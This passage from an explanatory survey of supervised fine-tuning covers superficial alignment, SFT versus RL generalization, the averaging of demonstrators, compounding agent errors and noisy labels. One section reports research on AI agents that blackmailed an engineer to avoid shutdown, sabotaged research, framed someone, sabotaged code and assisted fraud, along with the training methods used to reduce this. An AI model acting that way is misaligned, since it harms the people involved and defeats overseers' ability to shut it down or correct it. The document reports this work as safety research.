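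The base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the largest of them, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. This fits the findings on both sides, since most of the available performance takes very little information to reach and the rest takes a great deal. The definition therefore includes the target score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a length below which adaptation counts as superficial.

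Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the same measure to criticize a stricter test. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counted as superficial only what a model could gain by retraining its final layer, and concluded that reasoning tasks need more. They found that final-layer training gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, so the base model may still have the knowledge for a task when this training fails.

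Their results for fully trained models are harder to reconcile with the original hypothesis. For SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, the best program they found for the base model solved 58.4% of GSM8K and was over six gigabytes long. After the developers' later training, a tiny program was enough to solve 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues emphasize how much shorter the program became, but the best score also rose by 24 points, to a level that no program they tried could reach with the base model. The later training included GSM8K's own training problems and went beyond SFT, so the rise can't be credited to demonstrations in general.

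The hypothesis therefore seems about right for getting a capable base model to answer in an assistant's style, which is what LIMA tested. It is much less convincing for the training recipes of 2026. A thousand examples may only select a format, but Rufus-Air's 27 billion target tokens of mathematics, code and tool use are substantial training in their own right.

### Whether SFT memorizes

If SFT mostly selects a format, it could easily select one that is too specific. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested this by changing the rules of a task after training. In its card game, the model must combine four cards into an arithmetic expression equal to 24. Under the rules given in the training prompts, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. The test prompts changed these values to 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north"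 and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Each task had a text version and an image version.

Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the percentage of games won, or of navigation steps correct, under the changed rules.

| Task | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
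|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT made the model worse every time, and RL made it better. But RL gained only about three points in the card game, and in a separate experiment the gain almost vanished (0.48 points) when the model got one attempt per problem instead of several with feedback. The largest drop was in text navigation, from 80.8% to 1.3%, where a model that had been following the instructions correctly stopped doing so.

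Chu and colleagues had used only ideal single-step answers as demonstrations. To check whether this caused the failure, they tried examples that also contained mistakes and corrections. SFT still failed under the new rule, and they concluded that the cause was SFT itself and not the data. But face cards counted as 10 in these examples too, so the model could fit them without reading the rule.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure in the same card game and in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. To diagnose it, they built a "fake" version of Sokoban. The prompt called for moves written as the numbers 1 to 4, but the scoring program accepted only the original words, "up", "down", "left" and "right". The SFT models did almost as well on this version as on the original, which showed that they could still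 solve the puzzle but were ignoring the instruction on how to write moves, which had never changed in training.

Lin and colleagues' remedy was to vary that part. For each Sokoban example, they replaced the four commands with random words and gave their meanings in the prompt. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. Performance under unseen rules improved greatly, and performance on the original tasks hardly changed. Success in the fake version collapsed, as expected if the model now follows the prompt.

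The loss explains this result. When every demonstration counts a king as 10, a model that reads the rule and a model that always uses 10 can give the demonstrated tokens the same probability, and so have the same loss. When the values vary across demonstrations, only the model that reads the rule can predict the answers.

Varied prompts didn't help with harder puzzles, such as larger grids or five cards instead of four. For those, Lin and colleagues added worked reasoning to the demonstrations, and the combination matched or beat RL on their tests. However, the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on the same tasks, and they kept only its correct answers. SFT could pass on what RL had found, but this doesn't establish that SFT could have replaced RL.

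*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later reply, tests a broader kind of generalization, from mathematics to other areas such as science and planning. Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with RL raised its average score on twelve sets of tasks in those other areas from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem matched RL in mathematics but did worse in the other areas, especially when the answers came from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B. Answers sampled from the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B worked better, and a mixture of 70% from that model and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked best.

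Hou and colleagues then pointed out that the comparison had been unequal. RL generates eight attempts at each problem, while SFT had seen one answer. They enlarged the SFT set in steps:

- With about 39,000 examples, equal to the number of correct attempts in the RL run, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks.
- With about 138,000 examples, equal to all the attempts and including some 98,000 wrong ones, SFT was about level with RL.
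- With the same number of examples, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, SFT did better than RL.

Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers helped because many of them contain correct steps. They also had a model label the solution methods in the data. They found that larger sets cover more of the rare methods, and that the SFT models then used those methods more often on the other tasks.

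It is less certain that SFT can beat RL than that it can match it. When Hou and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. Some of the differences may also come from how answers were formatted. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%, far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. Its answers were probably in a form the scoring program couldn't read, much like those of the Olmo 3 model that scored zero on GSM8K.

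Both sides find that SFT on narrow data generalizes badly and that RL on the same prompts does not. For a highly simplified one-layer model, Hou and colleagues prove that RL generalizes whatever the mix of methods in the SFT data, while SFT generalizes only for methods that appear often enough. The two sides disagree about the cause. Chu and colleagues attribute the failure to SFT as a method, but the later experiments are evidence against this, since changing the data alone removed the failure. In both replies, however, the best data came largely from models that had already been through RL, so these experiments don't show whether SFT can do as well without RL somewhere in the process.

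RL's ability to cope with narrow prompts also needs explaining. One proposal is that RL selects its own data. In the common form of RL that Hou and colleagues used, the model learns from the differences in score among several attempts at a problem. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem, so training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage in models that process images to this effect, and proposes filtering SFT data to imitate it. Another proposal is that RL, which trains on the model's own outputs, changes the model less than SFT does and so makes it forget less.

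### Demonstrating the reasons for a choice

The same problem arises when a model is learning ethical behavior. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models, acting as agents in fictional companies, sometimes did serious harm to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train its models not to do this. Its main measure is the rate of misbehavior across three such scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 22% before this training.

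To train a model on situations like the test, researchers generated scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, sampled responses, and kept about 10,000 in which the AI declined to use them. SFT on these 30 million tokens lowered the rate of unethical behavior on the test only to 15%, even though every example showed the right choice in a very similar situation.

Next, they sampled responses with added prompt instructions that encouraged the model to consider its ethical obligations, then removed those instructions before training. The resulting responses made the same choices but explained them. SFT on the best version lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

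Finally, they tried a dataset quite different from the test. In these conversations the user faces a dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight, and Claude gives advice. Just 3 million tokens of this achieved the same improvement as the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods.

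SFT was only one of the methods that Kutasov and colleagues tried:

| Training material | Type of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Declining in test-like scenarios | SFT | Misbehavior from 22% to 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | SFT | About 3%, or 1% with more data |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | SFT | About 1%, with 3 million tokens |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories about well-behaved AIs | Next-token training on whole documents, then ordinary SFT | Blackmail from 65% to 19% |
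| Harmful requests with varied instructions and unneeded tools | RL | Faster improvement than with simpler requests |

The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The documents about it had no prompt and response, so they weren't demonstrations in the usual sense, although training on them uses the same loss. The blackmail figures come from different models than the other figures, so the two aren't directly comparable. Kutasov and colleagues report that using the SFT datasets' prompts in RL had similar effects, which suggests that the content of the training mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL.

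The improvement from training on advice came mostly from the quality of the responses. Claude had rewritten each one with the relevant part of the constitution at hand, and without that rewriting the rate was 19%, worse than for the plainest test-like data. The experiments therefore don't quite show that unfamiliar situations make better training data than familiar ones. The change of situation helps mainly by making the improvement more believable, because a model that had learned only to recognize the test would gain nothing from training on advice.

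The rewriting also shows that SFT can improve a model using demonstrations the model wrote itself. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and revised the advice with the help of extra instructions and the constitution, and training on the result made the same model behave far better than it had before. It learned to imitate the output it had produced with this help, and afterwards it behaved more like that without the help.

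Kutasov and colleagues caution that they ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and can't rule out harmful behavior that their tests miss. Two months later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

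## Why the model averages its demonstrators, and when the average beats them

SFT data usually come from many demonstrators of uneven skill. With enough data, cross-entropy training makes the model a mixture of them, assigning each response the probability that a randomly chosen demonstrator would write it. Samples drawn directly from this mixture are only as good as the average demonstrator's work. But if sampling favors the most likely answers, the model can do better than every demonstrator.

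### The mixture of demonstrators

Suppose k demonstrators answer the same kinds of prompts, and each demonstration comes from one of them picked at random. If demonstrator i writes response y to prompt x with probability q_i(y | x), the responses in the data follow the distribution

$$\bar q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i(y \mid x)$$

With unlimited data, a model p's expected loss on prompt x, summed over the tokens of the response, is again the demonstrators' entropy H, which training can't change, plus a divergence:

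$$-\sum_y \bar q(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x) = H(\bar q) + D_{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p)$$

The divergence is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t:

$$D_{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p) = -\sum_y \bar q \log \frac{p}{\bar q} \;\ge\; \sum_y \bar q \left(1 - \frac{p}{\bar q}\right) = 1 - \sum_y p \;\ge\; 0$$

The sums run over the responses that at least one demonstrator might write. Equality holds only if p equals q̄ for every response, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the mixture exactly. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this result to develop a theory of when a model can outperform the people it imitates.

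Researchers call this quantity the forward KL divergence, with the data first and the model second. RL with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model lowers a divergence in the reverse direction, which has different effects.

A model trained with cross-entropy learns the mixture of its demonstrators' answers rather than a compromise between them. Suppose half the demonstrators say to boil an egg for six minutes and half say ten. The model outputs six half the time and ten half the time. A model that predicted a single number, trained to minimize squared error, would output eight, which nobody recommended.

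The same is true of long responses, although the model writes them one token at a time. At each step, the ideal model's next-token distribution is

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_i w_i \, q_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad w_i = \frac{q_i(y_{<t} \mid x)}{\sum_j q_j(y_{<t} \mid x)}$$

The weight w_i is the probability that demonstrator i wrote the text so far. If half the demonstrators always answer in bullet points and half in prose, the first token is a bullet half the time. After a bullet, all the weight moves to the demonstrators who use bullets, and the rest of the response follows their habits. A sample from the ideal model therefore reads like the work of one demonstrator chosen at random.

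Real models only approximate the mixture of their demonstrators, and because they learn from similar prompts together, they can produce answers that blend several of them. When a model can't represent the mixture exactly, the closest fit under the forward divergence tends to be too broad. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) identifies a more serious problem, proving that maximizing likelihood over a restricted class of models can fail even when every demonstration is correct.

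### The quality ceiling at temperature 1

Let r(x, y) be a score for how good response y is. The expected quality of a model or a demonstrator on prompt x is the average score of its responses, weighted by their probabilities. For the mixture,

$$R(\bar q) = \sum_y \bar q(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(q_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(q_i)$$

The middle step holds because the expected score is linear in the probabilities, and the last step holds because an average can't exceed its largest term. The argument still holds after averaging over prompts. This is Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues, that the ideal model can't beat the best demonstrator when sampled at temperature 1.

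The equation also implies that the model's expected quality equals the average of the demonstrators' expected qualities, which is a more exact result than the ceiling. If three labelers' responses average 4, 5 and 9 out of 10, the model's will average 6. Karpathy's phrase "average data labeler" is literally correct if "average" describes the quality of the responses and not their content.

The proof assumes that the model samples at temperature 1 and that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every prompt. If either assumption fails, the model can outperform its best demonstrator.

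### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose every demonstrator answers a certain kind of question correctly 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers, each 10% of the time. An SFT model that has learned this mixture is also right 40% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the sampling program squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the chance of a right answer is 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%. Greedy decoding gives the right answer every time.

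Now suppose the demonstrators are still right 40% of the time, but share a misconception and give the same wrong answer the other 60%. Lowering the temperature then makes the model worse.

| Sampling | Six unrelated errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

So low temperature works like a vote among the demonstrators. The right answer doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any single wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low temperature takes the model past its best demonstrator if and only if greedy decoding does. (Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the usual one, but both approach greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero.)

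They also prove that a single demonstrator is enough if that person usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks one at random. This resembles the "clean-up effect" that Bain and Sammut saw in their autopilots, but here the random errors disappear during sampling instead of training.

More training doesn't necessarily fix a shared mistake. *SIMIT* (2026) analyzes methods that keep training a model on a question by rewarding answers that agree with the model's own majority. If the majority is wrong at first, these methods usually reinforce the error. A wrong answer that starts with a probability of at least 0.75 has at least a 98% chance of remaining the majority answer throughout ten rounds of 32 samples each. This result applies to training on one question in isolation. Training on many questions at once can sometimes avoid this.

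For a language model, the vote also takes place token by token, which can change the result. Suppose ten demonstrators name the capital of Australia. Four write "Canberra". The other six begin "I think", then two write "Canberra" and four write "Sydney". Six of the ten are right, but greedy decoding picks "I think", the most common opening, and then "Sydney", the most common answer after that opening. The proofs don't cover this case because they treat each answer as a single choice.

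Voting also works much better for some requests than for others. On a factual question, people who know the answer tend to agree and people who don't may make many different mistakes, so the most likely answer is often correct. In open-ended writing, good responses usually have little in common, while many people write the same clichés. If a hundred people each write the first line of a story, five may begin with "Once upon a time" while the other 95 all write something different. The stock phrase is then the most likely opening, even if most of the others are better. A low temperature therefore removes original ideas from stories in the same way that it removes scattered mistakes from factual answers. This loss is in addition to any variety that the model lost in training.

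### The chess experiment

Chess is a good test of this theory because players have numerical ratings and the quality of a move is easy to check. Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter transformers (the network design behind most language models) to predict the next character in game records from the website Lichess. The full collection had about a billion games. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data contained no ratings, board positions or rules, so the models had to learn how the pieces move from the moves alone.

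Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, above every player in their training data. At temperature 1 they didn't exceed those players' ratings, as Proposition 1 predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them at any temperature.

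To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took positions from 100 games that the model trained on the weakest players had played at temperature 0.001. At each position, they compared the move it had made with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average. The chance changed little in most positions but rose by more than five percentage points in some. The model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time at the low temperature, up from 22.6% at temperature 1. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at an important moment. If they blunder in different ways, choosing the most common move removes most of the blunders.

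The third model may also have failed because its demonstrators' errors varied too little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. Many stronger players may make the same mistakes. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of the moves that people had played in common positions, and found that it fell as the rating limit rose.

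That evidence is only suggestive. It comes from three datasets, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. Both models that improved also stopped at about the same rating, perhaps because a small network that plays without seeing the board cannot get much beyond 1500, whatever games it learns from.

Simulated experts give a more direct test, because researchers can control how the errors are distributed. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on text by simulated experts who each knew only part of it. When an expert didn't know a fact, the researchers substituted a random wrong answer of the right type, such as another country. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model got over 80% right under greedy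 decoding, but its accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to theirs.

*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) provides a contrast, although it studied a different question. It simulated three annotators for multiple-choice tests, one who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time, so on average 36.7% of the labels were correct. Wrong labels fell at random on the remaining options, so the errors were spread more thinly when there were more options. The table shows the results of ordinary SFT on these labels for the largest model tested, a 780-million-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5.

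| Test | Options | Labels on each wrong option | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after SFT on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 2 | 63.3% | 26.3% | 77.8% |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 31.7% | 43.9% | 71.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 21.1% | 61.4% | 71.6% |
| ARC | 4 | 21.1% | 53.7% | 64.8% |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 15.8% | 50.4% | 67.8% |

On questions with only two options, all the wrong labels gave the same answer, and the model was less accurate than its labels and much less accurate than random guessing. With three or more options, the correct answer was the most common label, and the model was more accurate than its labels. The comparison is imperfect because the tests differ in subject and difficulty and the model could already answer some of the questions before fine-tuning, but the results match what we would expect if the model learns to give the most common label.

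Voting can only find answers that some demonstrators give. Zhang and colleagues say their results are evidence only of the removal of errors, not of new abstract reasoning. They also found that several ordinary language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at low temperature, but in that experiment they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

### Other ways past the demonstrators

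*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists five ways an imitator can do better than the people it imitates: averaging out noise, specialization, interpolation, different prior assumptions and tacit knowledge.

When demonstrators specialize, the model can beat each of them even at temperature 1. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each give good answers to 90% of questions in their own field and 50% in the other's. On an equal mix of medical and legal questions, each scores 70%. If both answer every question, the model also scores 70%. But if each answers only questions in their own field, the model learns medicine from the doctor and law from the lawyer, and scores 90%. The quality ceiling doesn't apply here because the chance that a given demonstrator wrote the answer depends on the question.

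Abreu and colleagues put this in general form. Let g(a | x) be the probability that expert a is the one who answers question x, and r_x(a) the expected quality of that answer. With two experts, a and b, the model can only beat both if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

In other words, the people who answer a question must tend to be the ones who know more about it. In experiments testing this idea, each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it increased as the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects. Specialization also helps with shared misconceptions, which voting can't fix, because the people who hold a misconception no longer write most of the text about it.

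On the web, people largely choose what to write about, so the base model already has much of this benefit, though Cunningham notes that it will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. SFT can undo some of the benefit. InstructGPT's contractors answered customers' prompts even when they knew little about the subject. Cunningham warns that fine-tuning moves the model toward the answers of a small group of paid non-experts, and may make it worse at using specialist information. Companies that send medical prompts to physicians restore the match between person and question.

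Interpolation, which Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization, means combining facts when no single demonstrator knows all of them. One expert might know where a composer was born, and another might know who governs that town. When Abreu and colleagues asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model questions that needed facts from two experts, it answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rephrasing the training facts in more ways raised accuracy to 37%. Writing out the intermediate fact first raised it to over 60%, because that splits the question into two that individual experts can answer.

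A model might also beat its demonstrators because it has different prior assumptions, but this is more speculative. In Cunningham's example, a model trained on centuries of astronomical records might learn a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. It would then predict new observations better than people could, though it might still answer "no known pattern" when asked about the cycle, because an astronomer would say that. In 2023 he knew of no clear case of this in a language model.

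He also distinguishes between two standards for beating humans. Voting and specialization can make a model better than any single person over a range of questions, but on each question some demonstrator could have given an answer at least as good. To do better than the best person on every question, an imitator needs interpolation, better prior assumptions or tacit knowledge.

### Llama 2 and the difference between writing and judging

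Meta's Llama 2 team was less favorable about SFT. They argued that annotators write very differently from one another and that an SFT model learns all of this variation, including the worst examples. They also argued that the model's performance is limited by how well the most skilled annotators write. Yet they had found that the SFT model's responses were often as good as human-written ones.

These observations are more consistent than they seem. A sample from the mixture is, on average, exactly as good as a randomly chosen annotation, so the model should do about as well as the annotators in a comparison of this kind. It should also sometimes produce responses as bad as the worst ones in the data. Proposition 1 states the limit set by the best annotators, which depends on the same assumptions. That limit doesn't hold in general at low temperatures or when annotators specialize, and the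 model also has knowledge from pretraining that no annotator supplied.

The Llama 2 paper credits RL, not SFT, with making models write better than their annotators. It argues that people can judge work they couldn't produce. It also suggests that annotators differ less when they compare two responses than when they write one. Comparisons still aren't fully reliable, as the disagreements among InstructGPT's labelers showed.

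There are good reasons for judging to be easier than writing. A writer has to find a good response among an enormous number of possible ones and get every part of it right, while a judge only has to say which of two finished responses is better. Cunningham attributes the difference to tacit knowledge, which people use to judge but can't put into words. He compares it to memory, where people are much better at recognizing a word they have seen than at recalling it. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which a model trained on people's judgments of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. But he adds that the human writers may not have been aiming for the qualities the judges were looking for.

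Even a mediocre judge who can't write better answers than the model can improve its accuracy by choosing between its samples. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, and a judge who sees one right and one wrong answer picks the right one 70% of the time. If the judge chooses between two independent samples, both are right 16% of the time and exactly one is right 48% of the time. The chosen answer is then right with probability 0.16 + 0.48 × 0.7, or about 50%.

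### Errors that build up

The result that the ideal model equals the mixture covers only situations that demonstrators get into. In use, the model continues from its own text instead of a demonstrator's, and after a mistake that text may be unlike anything in the training data. The loss puts no weight on such text, so it doesn't determine what the model does next. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this covariate shift and explains that it can get worse as mistakes lead to less familiar situations, which cause more mistakes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) notes that a model trained this way gets no practice recovering from its own errors.

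A simple calculation gives the worst case. Suppose that at each of T steps the model has a probability ε of making its first mistake, and that after one mistake everything else goes wrong. A first mistake at step t spoils T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}$$

If a model has a 1% error rate and never recovers from an error, it averages up to 2.1 bad steps in a 20-step task and 8.2 in a 40-step task, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of bad steps. A model that recovered immediately would average 0.2 and 0.4. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) cites this quadratic growth as the classic argument against training agents only on a teacher's demonstrations.

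The problem is worst for agents, which may take dozens of actions in a row. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues measured it in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), using two models that had learned to fix software bugs from demonstrations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran the models and Claude 50 times each on ten problems, converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content, and measured the distance between each model's distribution and Claude's. The distance shrank slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. The distance between different sets of Claude's own runs stayed very low, so longer histories alone don't explain the growth.

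To remedy this, the researchers let the student start a problem and had Claude take over at a random turn. They kept only the runs that ended in a working fix, and trained the student only on Claude's part. The demonstrations therefore began in the kinds of trouble the student gets into. For a student with 32 billion parameters, 3,000 ordinary demonstrations raised the share of bugs fixed in a standard test, SWE-bench Verified, from 31.2% to 36.0%. A mixture of 961 ordinary demonstrations and 961 with a handover raised it to 39.0%. When the researchers also trained the student on its own part of these runs, almost all the benefit disappeared.

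Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used an older method from robotics called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher's share of the turns shrinks during training. At every turn, the teacher also provides the action it would have taken, and the student trains on that action. In theory, this reduces the growth of errors from quadratic to linear in the length of the task.

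Li and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the student to the teacher in situations the student had reached by itself. With SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, but then rose to about 0.126 as the student continued training on the teacher's demonstrations. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. A student with four billion parameters fixed 11.2% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs before training, 22.9% after SFT and 27.3% after DAgger. A student with eight billion parameters fixed 7.7%, 23.4% and 29.8%. SFT therefore produced most of the improvement despite its weakness, and it needs far less of the teacher's time than DAgger.

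Even on very simple tasks, a model's own errors can cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. In its experiments, models could keep going for longer if they saw only the most recent turns, and so fewer of their past mistakes. Telling them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarizes these experiments, larger models had the same weakness, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

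The mixture formula suggests one reason for self-conditioning. Suppose a careful demonstrator makes a mistake in 1% of steps and a careless one in 20%, and each wrote half the data. The ideal model then makes a mistake in the first step 10.5% of the time. If that step is a mistake, there is a 95% chance that the careless demonstrator wrote it, and the model's error rate for the next step rises to 19%. An accurate imitator should therefore make more mistakes when the text so far contains mistakes. However, the models in these experiments had other training besides SFT, so this can be only part of the explanation.

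The quadratic formula is also only an upper limit. Many mistakes are harmless or easy to undo, and the web contains a lot of text in which people notice and correct their errors, so a base model has some preparation for correcting its own. The finding about reasoning suggests that later training can teach a model to recover.

### Learning from unreliable demonstrators

Developers often can't tell which demonstrations are wrong, especially when the task is too hard for the people writing them. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) simulated this by having small models write demonstrations for larger ones. On school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, the larger model consistently did better than the small model it had learned from. But it copied many of the small model's errors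 and did much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations.

Their method, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to improve the training data instead of the model:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate SFT model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half that it hasn't seen.
3. Ask an annotator to compare each new answer with the original demonstration.
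4. Replace the original where the annotator prefers the new answer, up to a limit of 15% of the data per round.
5. Train a new model from the original base model on the revised data, and repeat.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in demonstrations it has trained on, so its answers would rarely be better than those demonstrations. The data improve as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. But the comparisons are necessary, since replacing demonstrations with the model's unchecked answers made performance worse.

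Ye and colleagues compared label refinement with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the model itself on the comparisons. When both the demonstrations and the comparisons were unreliable, DPO improved on SFT little or not at all, while label refinement improved the model in all four of their simulated settings. With a weak penalty for moving away from the SFT model, the DPO model learned the annotator's mistakes, but with a strong penalty it couldn't move far enough to correct the errors learned in SFT.

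They then repeated the experiment with people, who had one to two minutes to write each response and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One participant, asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method), described an unmapped forest in nature, and another replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Label refinement again did better than DPO. But working under time pressure isn't the same as doing a task beyond one's ability. The participants also accepted fewer of the model's answers in the second round than in the first, and Ye and colleagues didn't test RL with a separate reward model, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

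Another approach is to work out which annotators to trust. Ordinary SFT ignores who wrote each label. Ghiasvand and colleagues give every annotator i a reliability β_i between 0 and 1, and learn it along with the model. For a question with K possible answers, they assume that the annotator's label follows

$$P(y \mid x, i) = \beta_i \, p_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - \beta_i}{K}$$

That is, the annotator gives the model's answer with probability β_i and otherwise guesses at random. Training on this formula multiplies the usual gradient for each label by

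$$\frac{\beta_i\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\beta_i\, p_\theta(y \mid x) + (1 - \beta_i)/K}$$

If a question has four options and the model currently gives an annotator's label a probability of 0.2, the label has 88% of its normal effect when the annotator's reliability is 0.9, and 8% when it is 0.1. An annotator who often disagrees with what the model has learned from other annotators or from pretraining gradually loses influence.

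On the two-option PIQA test, this method scored 76.5%, compared with 26.3% for ordinary SFT, and came close to training on correct labels. It also worked with real annotators, raising a smaller model's accuracy at recognizing personal attacks in Wikipedia comments from 84.7% to 92.4%. But for that test Ghiasvand and colleagues combined the 150 most and 150 least accurate annotators, which favors a method that can tell them apart. Where all the annotators were trained raters of similar quality, the method made almost no difference.

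Training on the majority label was sometimes worse than training on every annotator's labels. On a task of labeling comments as toxic, neutral or healthy, SFT scored 66.6% with majority labels and 70.8% with all the labels, while the new method scored 73.1%. A majority vote keeps only the most common label, which is often wrong when many annotators are unreliable.

The formula works only with a fixed list of possible answers, because it assigns a probability to a random guess. It can be used for multiple-choice questions and classification, but not for the essays, explanations and code that make up most demonstrations for an assistant. For those, developers still rely on a person or another model to compare whole responses.

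## What happens to variety and creativity

An SFT model that fitted its data perfectly would vary its answers exactly as much as its demonstrators did. Yet researchers often find that SFT models reword a single answer where the base model gave several different ones. Both can be true, because a base model's variety comes from the whole web, including its mistakes and digressions, while the demonstrators may be just two language models. Whether SFT has narrowed a model's output therefore depends on whether it is compared with the base model or with the demonstrators.

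### Measuring variety

Every measure starts from several responses to the same prompt. The simplest ones count shared words and phrases, but two stories can have the same plot and hardly a phrase in common. To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For K responses with vectors e₁ to e_K, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, take the mean distance over all pairs:

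$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

They also report the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct responses. It comes from the K × K table of pairwise cosines. After dividing the table by K, one finds its eigenvalues λ_i and calculates

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

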